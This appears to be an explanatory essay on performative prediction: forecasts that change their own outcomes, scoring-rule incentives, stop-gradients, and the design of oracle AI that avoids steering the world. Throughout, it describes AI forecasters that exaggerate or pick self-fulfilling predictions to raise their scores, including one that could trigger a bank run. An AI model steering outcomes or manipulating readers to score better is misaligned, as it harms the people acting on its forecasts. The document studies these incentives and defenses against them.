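Suppose a charity will fund whichever of two projects has the better forecast. Project A has a 70% chance of success and project B has a 20% chance. The forecaster receives a quadratic score only for the funded project, because the other never produces a result. If the forecaster reports both chances honestly, the charity funds A and the forecaster's expected score is −0.21. If it falsely gives A a 10% chance, the charity funds B and the expected score rises to −0.16. The forecast for B is still accurate, and the false forecast for A is not scored.

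Oesterheld and colleagues trace this problem to work by Othman and Sandholm in 2010. Chen and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2014, in which the decision maker sometimes chooses at random, so that any forecast might be tested. The charity would then have to be willing to sometimes fund a project it expects to fail.

### Does the pursuit of accuracy justify it?

The site that publishes 100% can defend its choice on the grounds that its task was to score as well as possible for accuracy, and no other forecast would have scored better. Philosophers have debated a similar defence for beliefs rather than published forecasts.

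According to accuracy-first epistemology, a credence (a degree of belief, from 0 to 1) is good because of its accuracy, or closeness to the truth, and the rules of rational belief have authority because following them promotes accuracy. The quadratic score is a common measure of accuracy. It follows, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, that any other virtue of a credence, such as matching the evidence, must derive from accuracy. But if beliefs are a means to accuracy, it seems that a person should adopt a false belief whenever doing so would increase accuracy overall.

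Hilary Greaves pressed this point in *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), using cases in which a person's credence affects the facts. In the case she calls Promotion, Alice has an insecure boss who prefers to promote people who lack confidence. Alice can't fake a lack of confidence, so her chance of promotion is 1 − x, where x is her credence that she will get it. (The road whose drivers avoid predicted traffic jams has the same response function.) If Alice is sure of either outcome, the other one happens and her quadratic score is −1. A credence of 50% makes her chance 50% and gives her the best possible score, −0.25.

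So far, pursuing accuracy gives the sensible answer because the fixed point happens to be 50%, where pushing the chance up or down doesn't improve Alice's expected quadratic score. With a slightly different boss, her chance might be 0.9 − 0.5x, where x is her credence. The only credence that matches the chance it produces is then 60%, but Alice would expect a slightly better score with 57.5%, which she would know is too low because it makes her chance 61.25%.

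Greaves's harder case is Imps. Emily is looking at a child playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind, and each comes out with a chance of 1 − 0.5x, where x is her credence that the first child is there.

If Emily believes her eyes and sets x to 1, she is right about the first child, but each of the ten children in the summerhouse then has a 50% chance of coming out. Her best credence for each is 50%, which loses her 0.25 points per child and 2.5 in all. If she manages to be certain that there is no child in front of her, she loses a full point on that question, but all ten children will certainly come out. She can be certain of that too and lose nothing more, so her total is −1 instead of −2.5. Under this way of adding up the scores, denying what she sees gives her a better total whenever the summerhouse holds at least five children.

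Philosophers call this an epistemic bribe, and nearly everyone agrees that taking it would be irrational. Switching to another measure of accuracy doesn't help, because one can adjust the case so that taking the bribe improves accuracy under that measure too. A forecasting site could face the same choice if its score were the total over many questions, since one false forecast might raise the total by making ten other events more predictable. Greaves's examples of people who knowingly adopt false beliefs all involve several propositions at once. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that, in their own results, the same incentive can arise with a single forecast about a single event.

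### Beliefs that answer to the world

Someone who thinks that accuracy is the only basic good has to explain, in terms of accuracy alone, why Emily would be wrong to take the bribe. They can't simply give the natural reply, that her credence should follow the evidence in front of her, because that would add a separate rule.

In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein offer an explanation that distinguishes the state of having a certain credence from the act of adopting it. They judge an act by whether it changes the world in a desirable way, but a state of belief by whether it fits the world, so a belief is no better for having changed the world to fit it.

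They borrow an illustration from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If butter is on the list and the man buys margarine, he made his mistake in the shop and can't correct it by changing the list. If the detective writes down butter when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the notes, just as a belief is mistaken when it doesn't match the world.

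On this view, people should compare credences by how well each fits the world as they take it to be, ignoring how the world would have changed if they had held a different credence. Suppose Emily has taken the bribe, and all eleven children are now on the grass. She can see that a credence function which gives all eleven a probability of 1 fits the world better than hers. If she switched to it, the ten would each have only a 50% chance of coming out, and her accuracy would fall. Konek and Levinstein conclude that taking the bribe is the best act for someone who wants only accuracy, but that the state it puts her in is irrational.

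The standard accuracy arguments for obeying the laws of probability already compare credences while holding the facts fixed, so doing so here is less unusual than it may look. If those arguments counted the effects of adopting a credence, they would no longer support the laws in every case. In *Epistemic Utility Theory's Difficult Future*, Marxen finds further problems for theories that treat rational belief as a means of acquiring accuracy. These problems arise for credences about the future, which include forecasts.

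The distinction between states and acts does not settle the case of the forecasting site, because publishing a forecast is an act, and Konek and Levinstein hold that acts are good or bad according to what they cause. The site that publishes 100% may also have a flawless belief that the chance is now 80%. Its fault is that its report doesn't match its belief, and a theory of rational belief doesn't rule that out. Someone who wants to exclude steering must either add a requirement of honest reporting or grade the forecast itself as one would grade a belief, only by its fit to the world. Bengio and colleagues attempt the second with the disinterested predictor they want to build.

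Honest reporting also needs careful definition, because the site's honest estimate before publication, 50%, becomes false once published. The *Counterfactualism Handout* defends norms that depend on what would be true if one held a belief. It also cites a principle from Barnett that suits forecasts better: one may assert what would be sufficiently likely to be true if one asserted it. The claim that 60% of such campaigns will succeed passes this test because it would be true once published, while the claim that all of them will succeed fails. To apply the principle, the forecaster has to consider its effect on donors, but only to find out which forecast would be correct.

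### Choices that still look best once made

Decision theorists disagree about how to evaluate an act that is correlated with the state of the world. Under evidential decision theory, the act is evaluated by what it would indicate, and under causal decision theory, by what it would cause. The two evaluations differ for the site that publishes 90% only for unusually strong campaigns, because its 90% forecasts indicate that a campaign is strong and also cause donations.

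Richard Jeffrey, who developed the evidential theory, also described a test called ratifiability. A choice is ratifiable if it still looks best to someone who has already decided on it. Suppose the site has decided to publish 100% for the original campaign, and so expects the true chance to be 80%. Taking that chance as fixed, the site would expect a score of −0.16 for forecasting 80% and −0.20 for forecasting 100%, so 100% is not ratifiable. If the site switches to 80%, the chance becomes 70%, and a forecast of 70% looks better. Only 60% is ratifiable, because publishing it makes the true chance 60%.

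In a post on the Alignment Forum, Treutlein and Hudson use this idea to connect the two decision theories with the two kinds of forecast. They say that only fixed points are ratifiable for a score-maximiser that follows causal decision theory and believes its forecast is evidence about the outcome but not a cause of it. They say the same of a causal epistemic decision theory that Greaves discusses, in which a person keeps adjusting a credence while deliberating. Evidential epistemic decision theory corresponds to performatively optimal forecasts, because it evaluates each forecast together with everything the forecast indicates.

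An invented case can meet their condition. Suppose that the donors never read the site, but one rich backer knows its methods well enough to predict what it will publish, and has already based her gift on that prediction. The site's forecast then indicates how much she gave without affecting it. An evidential forecaster still publishes 100%, because a forecast of 100% is evidence of a generous gift. A causal forecaster reasons that the forecast cannot change what she has already given, and can settle only on 60%.

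Ordinary publication does not meet the condition, because donors give in response to the forecast and causal decision theory counts what an act causes. A causal forecaster that has decided on 100% will calculate that publishing 80% instead would lower the chance to 70% and its expected score to −0.22, so it will keep to 100%. The exaggerated forecast is therefore ratifiable. Emily is in the same position, since her belief does cause the children to come out, and Greaves found no epistemic decision theory that gave the intuitive verdict in such cases. Causal reasoning therefore does not prevent a forecaster from steering the outcome. To arrive at 60%, the forecaster has to compare forecasts as though the donors' response were already settled, even when it knows that the response depends on what it publishes.

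## What a stop-gradient removes and what it leaves

Gradient training can impose this kind of comparison, in which the donors' response is held fixed. It does so when the algorithm calculates how a small change in the forecast would affect the score if the outcome stayed the same.

### Two derivatives

Let S(p, q) be the expected score for publishing p when the true probability is q. Treutlein and Hudson use a general formula for proper scoring rules, which they take from a 2007 theorem by Gneiting and Raftery:

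S(p, q) = G(p) + g(p)(q − p).

G(p) is the expected score of an honest forecaster when the true probability is p, and g(p) is the slope of G at that point. The graph of G sags in the middle, and the formula gives its tangent line at p. For the quadratic score, G(p) = −p(1 − p) and g(p) = 2p − 1.

If q stays fixed, the derivative with respect to p is

g(p) + g′(p)(q − p) − g(p) = g′(p)(q − p),

where g′ is the rate at which the slope g changes. (For the quadratic score, g′ is always 2.) The derivative is positive when the forecast is too low and negative when it is too high, so training moves the forecast towards the truth.

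If the forecast influences the outcome, q is f(p). A small rise in p then also moves q, at the rate f′(p), and each unit of movement in q changes the expected score by g(p). The full derivative is therefore

g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p).

The product g(p)f′(p) is the influence term. A stop-gradient deletes it and leaves g′(p)(f(p) − p), the cut gradient.

For the fundraising campaign, with f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p and the quadratic score, the cut gradient is 2(0.3 + 0.5p − p) = 0.6 − p. The influence term is (2p − 1) × 0.5 = p − 0.5. Their sum is 0.1 for every forecast p.

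| Published forecast | Cut gradient | Influence term | Full derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6 | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 60% | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 80% | −0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 100% | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The influence term is negative below 50% and positive above it, because it pushes the forecast in whichever direction makes the outcome more predictable. It does not depend on the forecast's error.

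Suppose each training step adds a tenth of the derivative to the forecast, starting from 50%. The first step raises it to 51% with or without the stop-gradient. After ten steps the forecast is 56.5% with the stop-gradient and 60% without it. After fifty steps it is 59.9% with the stop-gradient, but without it the forecast has passed the fixed point and reached 100%.

The gap can be smaller. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's 2020 paper with Juan Perdomo and Tijana Zrnic gives the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast p. With one choice of numbers, the chance of heads is 0.5 + 0.2p. The cut gradient, 1 − 1.6p, is then zero at 62.5%, and the full derivative, 0.8 − 1.2p, is zero at about 66.7%.

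Sometimes there is no gap. Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, in *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020), describe a route that attracts more drivers when the predicted journey is short. Suppose the trip takes 30 minutes in good weather, rain adds 15, and each forecast minute above 30 shortens the trip by half a minute because fewer people drive. A forecast of 40 minutes on a rainy day then comes true, since 45 − 0.5 × 10 = 40. Its error is zero, so no other forecast can score better. The influence term creates a gap only when the forecast can change how uncertain the outcome is.

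In training code, a stop-gradient is a single instruction, called "detach" in the PyTorch programming library and "stop_gradient" in the TensorFlow library. For a forecast of 80%, the code calculates a 70% chance of success and an expected score of −0.22 with or without the instruction. Adding it changes only the derivative, from 0.1 to −0.2. The stop-gradient is a convention about what to differentiate. It returns its input unchanged, but the code treats its slope as 0. Treutlein and Hudson point out that no mathematical function behaves like this, because a function that always returns its input has a slope of 1.

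With the stop-gradient, the choice of scoring rule no longer determines where the forecast settles. The gradient that remains is zero at the campaign's fixed point under any smooth proper rule. By contrast, Oesterheld and colleagues found no such rule that makes every forecaster that maximises its score honest. Under the logarithmic score, for example, the remaining gradient is (f(p) − p) ÷ (p(1 − p)), so training settles at 60%, while a forecaster that maximises the score goes on to about 82%.

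The stop-gradient would also keep Emily from taking the bribe in Greaves's case. If we treat the other ten children's behaviour as fixed, the derivative of her score with respect to x, her credence that the child she can see is there, is 2(1 − x). This is positive for every x below 1, so following the gradient raises her credence until she is certain the child is there.

Whether the deletion is a defect depends on the forecaster's purpose. *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) splits the derivative into the same two parts for models with many parameters, and shows that gradient-based retraining uses only the cut gradient. The paper treats this as a fault because training is meant to achieve a low loss on the data the model will actually face. In one of its examples, retraining settles on a parameter twice as large as the best one. In the campaign, the stop-gradient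 prevents the site from gaining 0.04 points by exaggerating.

### Stable forecasts are fixed points

A forecast p* is performatively stable if p = p* maximizes S(p, f(p*)) over all forecasts p. The definition holds the probability f(p*) fixed as p varies, so it has a stop-gradient built in. Treutlein and Hudson prove that, under a strictly proper scoring rule, a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point.

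If p* is a fixed point, publishing it gives the event a probability of p*. Under a proper scoring rule, no forecast has a better expected score than p* when the true probability is p*, so p* is stable.

If p* is stable, then it is a best forecast for an event with probability f(p*). Under a strictly proper rule, the only best forecast for such an event is f(p*), so p* = f(p*).

The proof works for any number of outcomes.

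It does assume that the forecaster can publish any probability. Suppose the site's software offers only 30% and 70%. Publishing 70% makes the true chance 65%, which is closer to 70% than to 30%. Publishing 30% makes it 45%, which is closer to 30%. Both forecasts are therefore stable but wrong. A model that is too simple to express the correct forecasts has the same problem.

Training also has to reach the fixed point. Treutlein and Hudson prove that small enough steps along the cut gradient converge from any nearby starting point if the slope of f at the fixed point is below 1 and g′ is positive there. A forecast slightly above the fixed point then exceeds the probability it produces, so the gradient lowers it. If the slope is above 1, readers overreact, and the gradient moves the forecast away from the fixed point. Steep negative slopes don't prevent convergence if the steps are small. In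 the example of the road that drivers avoid, where f(p) = 1 − p, steps of a tenth of the derivative take a forecast from 30% to 38%, then 42.8%, then 45.7%, although full retraining never reaches 50%.

For models with many parameters, the known guarantees are stricter. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner and colleagues measure how far the data shift when the parameters change by one unit. Gradient descent converges if this sensitivity is below the penalty's minimum curvature divided by a bound on how fast the penalty's gradient can change. Above that threshold, no choice of step sizes works in some cases. For a single forecast with the quadratic score, this condition puts the same limit on the slope as the one for retraining. The road example narrowly fails this condition, but training with small steps still converges there, because failing the condition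 doesn't rule out convergence.

The guarantee generally doesn't cover neural networks either, because their penalty is not curved in this way as a function of the parameters. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) makes the data depend on the network's predictions instead of its parameters. This suits forecasting better because readers see only the forecast. By the chain rule, the derivative with respect to each parameter is the derivative with respect to the forecast multiplied by that parameter's effect on the forecast. Deleting the influence term from the forecast derivative therefore also deletes it from the parameter derivatives.

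### Knowledge of f stays in the model

A stop-gradient has an effect only when the training algorithm calculates derivatives. The model calculates its forecast from the question in the same way with or without it. If the model has learned how donors respond, that knowledge remains in its parameters and can affect every forecast it makes.

Suppose a model can compute f, solves for the fixed point, and then publishes 60% plus an adjustable margin k. With the full derivative, the score improves at a rate of 0.1 as k rises, so training increases the margin until the forecast reaches 100%. With the stop-gradient, the derivative is −k, so training shrinks the margin to zero whether it started positive or negative. In both cases the model computes f equally well and needs it to find the 60%.

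The stop-gradient removes the reward for exploiting f. In this example, it also makes any exaggeration lower the score that training is meant to raise. This applies only to forecasts scored in training, and a model might come to steer outcomes even without being rewarded for it.

Treutlein and Hudson describe the same division as a game between two parts of an oracle. One part chooses a forecast p to maximise S(p, q), taking the belief q as given. The other chooses q to match f(p), so it must know how the world responds. The choices are in equilibrium, meaning neither part can do better by changing its own, exactly when p is a fixed point. In another version of the game, the forecasting part moves first and takes into account that q will match f(p). Its best choice is then the performatively optimal forecast, which for the campaign is 100%. The oracle has the same knowledge of f in both versions.

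Training can teach the model about f even with the stop-gradient in place. When a developer asks how likely success is if the site publishes 90%, the 90% is part of the question. The gradient moves the model's answer towards 75%. Nobody publishes that answer to the donors, so it has no influence on them that the model could exploit.

The forecast also keeps its real effect on donors.

### Training on records of the past

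Developers can leave out the influence term by training on old records, on live outcomes, or on simulated consequences. They need to write a stop-gradient into the code only when they train on simulated consequences.

The campaigns in an archive are over, so f′ is zero throughout training and the influence term vanishes by itself. Treutlein and Hudson suggest that a model trained on an archive may learn a great deal about the world, and may learn to report what it believes, without ever learning to choose forecasts for their effects. Choosing forecasts that way would bring no advantage on data the model cannot change.

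However, training on an archive doesn't teach a model to find fixed points either. Suppose 40% of campaigns succeeded when the site published a forecast of 20%. A model trained only on those results learns to forecast 40%. If publishing 40% then raises the success rate to 50%, the forecast is too low, and nothing in the archive corrects it. The model might know enough about donors to work out a forecast that would stay accurate once published. But whether it does so when asked for a public forecast depends on its habits, which training on the archive never tested.

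### Training on live outcomes

A site can instead publish a forecast, wait for the result, and adjust the model after each campaign. If it publishes 80%, 70% of the campaigns succeed. Each success pushes the forecast up at a rate of 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and each failure pushes it down at a rate of 2 × 0.8 = 1.6. The average push is

0.7 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 1.6 = −0.2,

which is exactly the cut gradient at 80%. Nobody has written a stop-gradient. The algorithm receives each outcome as a bare 1 or 0, with no formula linking it to the forecast, so it treats the outcome as a constant. Donors still respond to the forecast, which is why 70% of the campaigns succeed and not 50%, but their response does not enter the derivative.

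The site gets the cut gradient because it differentiates the score of each actual outcome and then averages the results. If it averaged over outcomes before differentiating, it would also have to differentiate the probabilities, which would add the influence term.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this kind of live training converges to a performatively stable model below their threshold. In their experiments, releasing a new model after every example generally worked better than releasing one after each batch when the model had a weak effect on the data, and worse when the effect was strong. Averaging over old outcomes doesn't change where the training settles. Treutlein and Hudson analyse Stuart Armstrong's proposal for an oracle that learns from its average past score, and find that if its forecast settles strictly between 0% and 100%, it settles on a fixed point.

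Evaluations can hold outcomes fixed in the same way. One common measure is regret, the amount by which the best alternative would have outscored the forecaster. If the evaluator scores the alternatives on the outcomes that the published forecasts produced, a site that publishes 100% has a regret of 0.04 per campaign, because 80% would have scored better on the same campaigns, and a site that publishes 60% has none. If the evaluator instead scores each alternative on the outcomes it would have produced, the site that publishes 100% has no regret, and the honest site, which publishes 60%, has a regret of 0.04. Treutlein and Hudson prove, under some continuity conditions, that average regret with outcomes held fixed falls to zero exactly when average error does.

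They also show that a crowd can shrink the influence term without changing the gradient. In their model of a prediction market, the published forecast is a weighted average of the traders' forecasts, so each trader's influence term is multiplied by that trader's weight. With the quadratic score and a slope of 0.5, a trader with 1% of the weight misstates the event's true chance by at most a quarter of a percentage point. One large trader can still pull the market's forecast away from the true chance, even though each small trader reports it almost exactly.

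In live training, unlike training on an archive, the model's forecasts help create its later training data. Bengio and colleagues exclude this feedback within a training run, even though the ordinary gradient has no term for the forecasts' influence. Their rule also covers the choice between saved versions of the model.

### Simulated consequences

An ordinary gradient does include the influence term when the training code calculates what a forecast would cause. Suppose developers simulate donors so that their model can practise making public forecasts. The model forecasts 80%, the simulator calculates a 70% chance of success, and the code calculates the expected score. Because each step is a formula, the algorithm differentiates the score with respect to the forecast through the donors' response, unless the developers prevent it, and obtains the full derivative of 0.1.

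To prevent this, they can detach the released forecast, so that the simulator receives 80% as a constant. The code still compares the model's 80% with the simulated 70%, and the derivative is −0.2. Bengio and colleagues require this detachment whenever a released forecast appears in a simulation of later effects, so that no signal flows back through it into the predictor. The requirement also applies after training, if the system revises an answer based on its simulated effects.

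Even with this cut, if the simulated donors are part of the model being trained, training could raise the simulated score by changing the model's estimates of how donors respond. Suppose the estimated response function is 0.3 + sp, where s is the current estimate of the slope. After a forecast of 80%, the simulated chance of success is 0.3 + 0.8s. At this forecast, the expected score rises by g(0.8) = 0.6 for each unit of simulated chance, so the derivative of the expected score with respect to s is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Training would push s above the value supported by the records, making the simulated donors too suggestible, because success is easier to predict when donors are more suggestible.

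Bengio and colleagues sketch a two-part objective that prevents beliefs from shifting for this reason:

J(Q) = J_past(Q_past; D) + J_future(Q_future; sg(Q_past)).

J is a penalty to minimise, D is the fixed dataset, and sg is the stop-gradient. Q_past contains the predictor's explanatory beliefs about the events in the data, their causes, and the mechanisms at work. Q_future contains its beliefs about later events, including the consequences of releasing a forecast. J_past fits the explanatory beliefs to the data. J_future then trains the beliefs about consequences to agree with the explanatory beliefs, and the stop-gradient prevents J_future from changing the explanatory beliefs.

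For example, suppose the predictor has learned from the records that the slope is 0.5, but predicts that publishing 90% would give the campaign a 70% chance. That slope implies a 75% chance (0.3 + 0.5 × 0.9). Without the stop-gradient, training could reduce the conflict by lowering the slope towards 0.44, which would imply about 70%. With it, training can only move the 70% up to 75%. The predictor therefore uses what it learned about donors to predict a forecast's effect, and those predictions can't change what it learned. This works only if the mechanisms behind past events also govern future ones, as the design assumes.

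Bengio and colleagues offer the two-part objective as one sufficient way to meet their informal rule that training must never reward or select a predictor for the consequences of its answers. They also use a mathematical symmetry to define a formal condition, consequence-invariant training, but they say they have not yet analysed whether the objective satisfies it. The objective is only an outline, so a developer would still have to decide how to calculate each part and how to sort a large model's beliefs into explanations and consequences. In a neural network, the same parameters usually encode both, so freezing the explanatory beliefs is harder than freezing a separate number such as s.

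### Training methods that bring the influence term back

A stop-gradient blocks derivatives, but some training methods do not need the derivative of the score. They try different answers and make the ones that score well more likely. The score of a published forecast includes any effect the forecast had on the outcome.

Policy-gradient methods, which are common in reinforcement learning, work this way. The model varies its answers at random, and the algorithm makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Suppose the site's forecasts vary around the fixed point, with half of them at 55% and half at 65%. Their expected scores are −0.245 and −0.235. The 65% forecasts score higher because they lead to a success rate of 62.5% instead of 57.5%, which makes the results more predictable. The algorithm therefore shifts the forecasts upwards, even though it has no model of donors and its developers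 may never have thought about them. The difference of 0.01 over ten percentage points is a slope of 0.1, which is the full derivative.

(Luck in individual campaigns hides so small a difference for a long time. The site would need about 940 campaigns at each forecast before the standard error fell to half of the difference. This slows the drift without changing its average direction, and a simulator can supply thousands of campaigns cheaply.)

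Value learning reaches 100% more directly. It tries forecasts at random, estimates each one's average score, and publishes the forecast with the highest estimate. For the campaign, the estimates approach −0.24 for 60% and −0.20 for 100%. Treutlein and Hudson point out that both methods produce performatively optimal forecasts in this setting.

There is some experimental evidence that value learning exploits such opportunities. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes simple tests that a learning algorithm fails if it improves its performance by changing the data it later receives. Q-learning, a standard form of value learning, sometimes failed, as did meta-learning, in which one training process tunes another. Both passed when the experimenters used a mitigation they had designed for the purpose.

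Developers can also restore the influence term deliberately. Izzo and colleagues estimate it from the differences between successive releases. If 55% of campaigns succeed after a forecast of 50%, and 60% succeed after a forecast of 60%, the slope of f is 0.5 and the influence term at 60% is 0.1. Their algorithm adds this estimate to the cut gradient and, under their assumptions, converges to the performatively optimal model. It needs at least as many past releases as the model has parameters, so it can't be used for a large neural network. Policy gradients don't have this requirement, so the term is more likely to return through them in a large model.

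Whether training includes the influence term therefore depends on both the data and the method.

| Training data | Ordinary gradient | Policy gradient or value learning |
|---|---|---|
| Records of the past | absent | absent |
| Live outcomes | absent | present |
| Simulated consequences, released forecast detached | absent | present |
| Simulated consequences, nothing detached | present | present |

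Reinforcement learning on an archive of settled questions does not reward steering, because trying a different forecast cannot change an old result. The same algorithm does reward steering once its forecasts reach people before the outcome. Applying a stop-gradient to the released forecast in a simulator does not prevent this, because the algorithm uses only the value of the score, not its derivative. The Scientist AI's rules exclude this case because they forbid any training signal that depends on consequences, not just derivatives.

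Developers may still want reinforcement learning for a model that writes out its reasoning and then its forecast as text, because an ordinary gradient cannot pass through the choice of words. Treutlein and Hudson note that decoupled approval, which Uesato and colleagues proposed in 2020, could then reproduce the effect of a stop-gradient. The model draws two forecasts independently, and the site publishes one and scores the other. If the forecasts vary between 55% and 65%, the published ones produce an average success rate of 60%, whichever forecast the site scores. At that rate, forecasts of 55% and 65% have the same expected score, −0.2425, so training does not push the model away from 60%.

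## When several forecasts would each come true

In the fundraising campaign, an honest forecaster can only forecast 60%, because that is the only fixed point. Some events have several fixed points. For those events, an honest forecaster that knows exactly how its readers will respond still has to choose which outcome to bring about.

### A bank run

Suppose a forecaster publishes the probability p that a certain bank will fail this month. The bank is sound, but it cannot repay all its depositors at once. If they expect it to survive, they leave their money where it is and the bank survives. If they expect it to fail, they all withdraw their money and it fails. Let the true chance of failure after publication be

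f(p) = 3p² − 2p³.

A forecast comes true when f(p) − p is zero. This difference equals p(2p − 1)(1 − p), so the fixed points are 0%, 50% and 100%. The true chance is 35.2% if the forecaster publishes 40%, and 64.8% if it publishes 60%.

Under the quadratic score, with a stop-gradient on the depositors' response, the derivative is 2p(2p − 1)(1 − p). Training therefore lowers any forecast below 50% and raises any forecast above it. Each training step here adds a tenth of the derivative to the forecast.

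| Training steps | Start at 40% | Start at 50% | Start at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26.3% | 50% | 73.7% |
| 20 | 8.5% | 50% | 91.5% |
| 30 | 1.2% | 50% | 98.8% |

A forecast stays at 50% only if it starts at exactly 50%. The slope of f at that point is 1.5, so depositors overreact to any small change in the forecast.

The forecasts of 0% and 100% are both perfectly accurate and earn the best possible score, zero, even though the bank stays open after one and collapses after the other. Comparing either forecast with its outcome would reveal no error.

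The stop-gradient doesn't affect which of the two forecasts training reaches. It deletes the influence term, 6p(2p − 1)(1 − p), which always has the same sign as the derivative that remains. Keeping the term would make the derivative four times as large without changing the direction in which it pushes the forecast.

A forecaster that compares all possible forecasts by their expected score is more dangerous. Suppose the bank has a 10% chance of failing even when depositors are calm, so that 10% and 100% would each come true. Both forecasts are honest, but 10% has an expected score of −0.09 and 100% has a score of zero. The forecaster publishes 100% and starts a run, because a certain failure is easier to predict than a probable survival. Rubi and Johannes give this as a reason to avoid oracles that take their own effects into account, since such an oracle could pick the fixed point with the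 least uncertainty. Training with the stop-gradient would leave the forecast at 10% if it started close enough to it.

When several forecasts would each come true if published, a forecaster can steer the outcome by choosing among them, even if it is required to be honest. That requirement would have prevented steering in the campaign, where the forecaster had to publish a false number to change the result.

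### When the evidence cannot decide

In Leap, another of the cases in Greaves's *Epistemic Decision Theory*, Bob is about to jump across a chasm. Confidence helps him, and his chance of getting across equals his credence that he will. The response function is f(p) = p, so every credence from 0 to 1 matches the chance it produces.

Bob can know all of this from his evidence and still not know what to believe. Emily, in the case of the children on the grass, could at least believe what she saw. The quadratic score gives Bob a reason to be certain, but he scores equally well whether he is certain that he will fall or certain that he won't. He prefers to be certain that he won't because he wants to live, but wanting to live isn't evidence that he will. Training with a stop-gradient can't decide between them either, because the derivative is zero at every credence, so his credence stays where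 it started.

One such choice may not matter much, but a series of them can. Bengio and colleagues describe a number that goes up or down by one at each step. If the released forecast is between 25% and 75%, the chance of a rise equals the forecast, so every forecast in this range comes true. Suppose a predictor chooses its forecasts to bring the number to 20. It can forecast a 75% chance of a rise whenever the number is below 20, and a 25% chance whenever it is above. Starting from zero, the number rises by half a unit per step on average, reaches 20 after about 40 steps and then stays nearby. About 75% of the events given a 75% chance happen, so the predictor's record is excellent.

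Bengio and colleagues' formal condition of consequence-invariance excludes this strategy. The example's rules stay the same if one swaps up and down throughout and reverses the forecasts to match. An invariant predictor must therefore give mirrored forecasts, such as a 70% chance of a rise at 5 and a 30% chance at −5. It can't push the number upwards from both places, as it would need to in order to reach 20 from anywhere below.

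The condition allows a predictor to drive the number back to zero, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries the world has. The protection would probably be weak for a bank. Failure and survival have different causes and consequences, so swapping them would change the rest of the world too.

### What makes the choice

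With the stop-gradient, whether the model learns to predict a run depends on its starting forecast and can also depend on chance. Suppose the forecast is 45% and the developers adjust the model after each bank, again by a tenth of the derivative. The average adjustment lowers the forecast. But the next bank has a 42.5% chance of failing, and if it does, the forecast jumps to 56%, where the average adjustment raises it.

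A predictor that already knows f can solve for a fixed point before publishing anything. Its method then makes the choice.

| Method of solving f(p) = p for the bank | Forecast published |
|---|---|
| Replace p with f(p) repeatedly, starting from 40% | 0% |
| Replace p with f(p) repeatedly, starting from 60% | 100% |
| Halve the range, trying 50% first | 50% |
| Try each percentage from 100% downwards and stop at the first that comes true | 100% |
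| Shrink the gap between p and f(p) in small steps, starting from 60% | 50% |

A programmer might choose between these methods for their speed, without noticing that the choice could close a bank.

A predictor's own preference could also determine which forecast it gives. In the weaker campaign, a forecaster had to value each success at more than 0.2 points of score before it would sacrifice accuracy to influence the outcome. In the bank example, neither forecast sacrifices accuracy, so even a slight preference for failure or survival is enough. Training on accuracy would not correct this preference, because the derivative is zero at both forecasts.

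Treutlein and Hudson claim that an oracle with a stop-gradient does not optimise its choice of fixed point, which depends instead on where the search starts and how it proceeds. They think this is safer than an oracle that chooses a fixed point to suit its own goals, which may not match ours. That seems right, but an unoptimised choice can still be bad. If the forecast for the bank starts at a random point between 0% and 100%, training ends at a forecast that causes a run half the time. Treutlein and Hudson say that such an oracle could be safer if the only fixed point is safe, or if a randomly chosen one is likely to be.

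They also warn that an oracle with a stop-gradient may optimise outcomes in order to find a fixed point. The last method in the table shows how this can happen. The square of the gap between p and f(p) has the derivative

2(p − f(p))(1 − f′(p)).

The factor 1 − f′(p) includes the depositors' response to a change in the forecast, which a stop-gradient ignores. At 60%, f′ is 1.44, so raising the forecast would raise the true chance even faster and widen the gap between them. The method therefore lowers the forecast until it reaches 50%. Training with the stop-gradient raises it from 60% to 100%.

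A solver of this kind is already choosing a forecast for its effect. It works out how each candidate forecast would affect the depositors and keeps the one that best agrees with the result. Agreement is the only criterion, so the solver gives no weight to whether the bank fails. If few outcomes agree with their own forecasts, it will select one of those few, whatever else that outcome involves.

Several oracles can carry out such a search together even if none of them accounts for its own influence. Rubi and Johannes imagine that two companies each build a counterfactual oracle, which predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, but which still predicts that people will read the other oracle's answer. If both companies asked about the bank, and each oracle predicted that the other would publish 60%, each would answer 64.8%. If each then predicted 64.8% from the other, it would answer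 71.6%, and further rounds would move both answers towards 100%.

Rubi and Johannes suggest that an oracle could avoid the search by predicting a world in which a simple, fixed forecast replaces its own. If the replacement forecast for the bank were 5%, the oracle would answer f(0.05), or about 0.7%. This answer is unique and nearly true once published. But whoever chose 5% determined that the answer would be low, since a replacement of 95% would have produced an answer of 99.3%.

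### Forecasts that come true and do harm

Even when most forecasts change little, the search for one that comes exactly true can end at a destructive one. Suppose a charity raises £10,000 a week, and one donor adds £1 whenever the published forecast would otherwise be exactly right. A forecast of £10,000 then misses by £1, and so does a forecast of £10,001. If the forecast were £0, everyone would believe that the charity had collapsed. Its supporters would leave, and it would close and raise nothing, so £0 is the only forecast that would come exactly true.

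A sensible forecaster would accept an error of £1, or one part in 10,000, in order to publish a far better forecast. A solver that required the forecast to match the outcome exactly would return £0 instead.

Stuart Armstrong argues that self-confirming forecasts can be arbitrarily bad. A forecast only has to match the world it produces, and that world can be very different from the one without the forecast. In *Predicting perverse donors*, he says we expect the two worlds to be similar because we assume that a prediction won't change behaviour much. An AI that only predicts cannot act directly, but its prediction could lead people to do things they would never otherwise have thought of.

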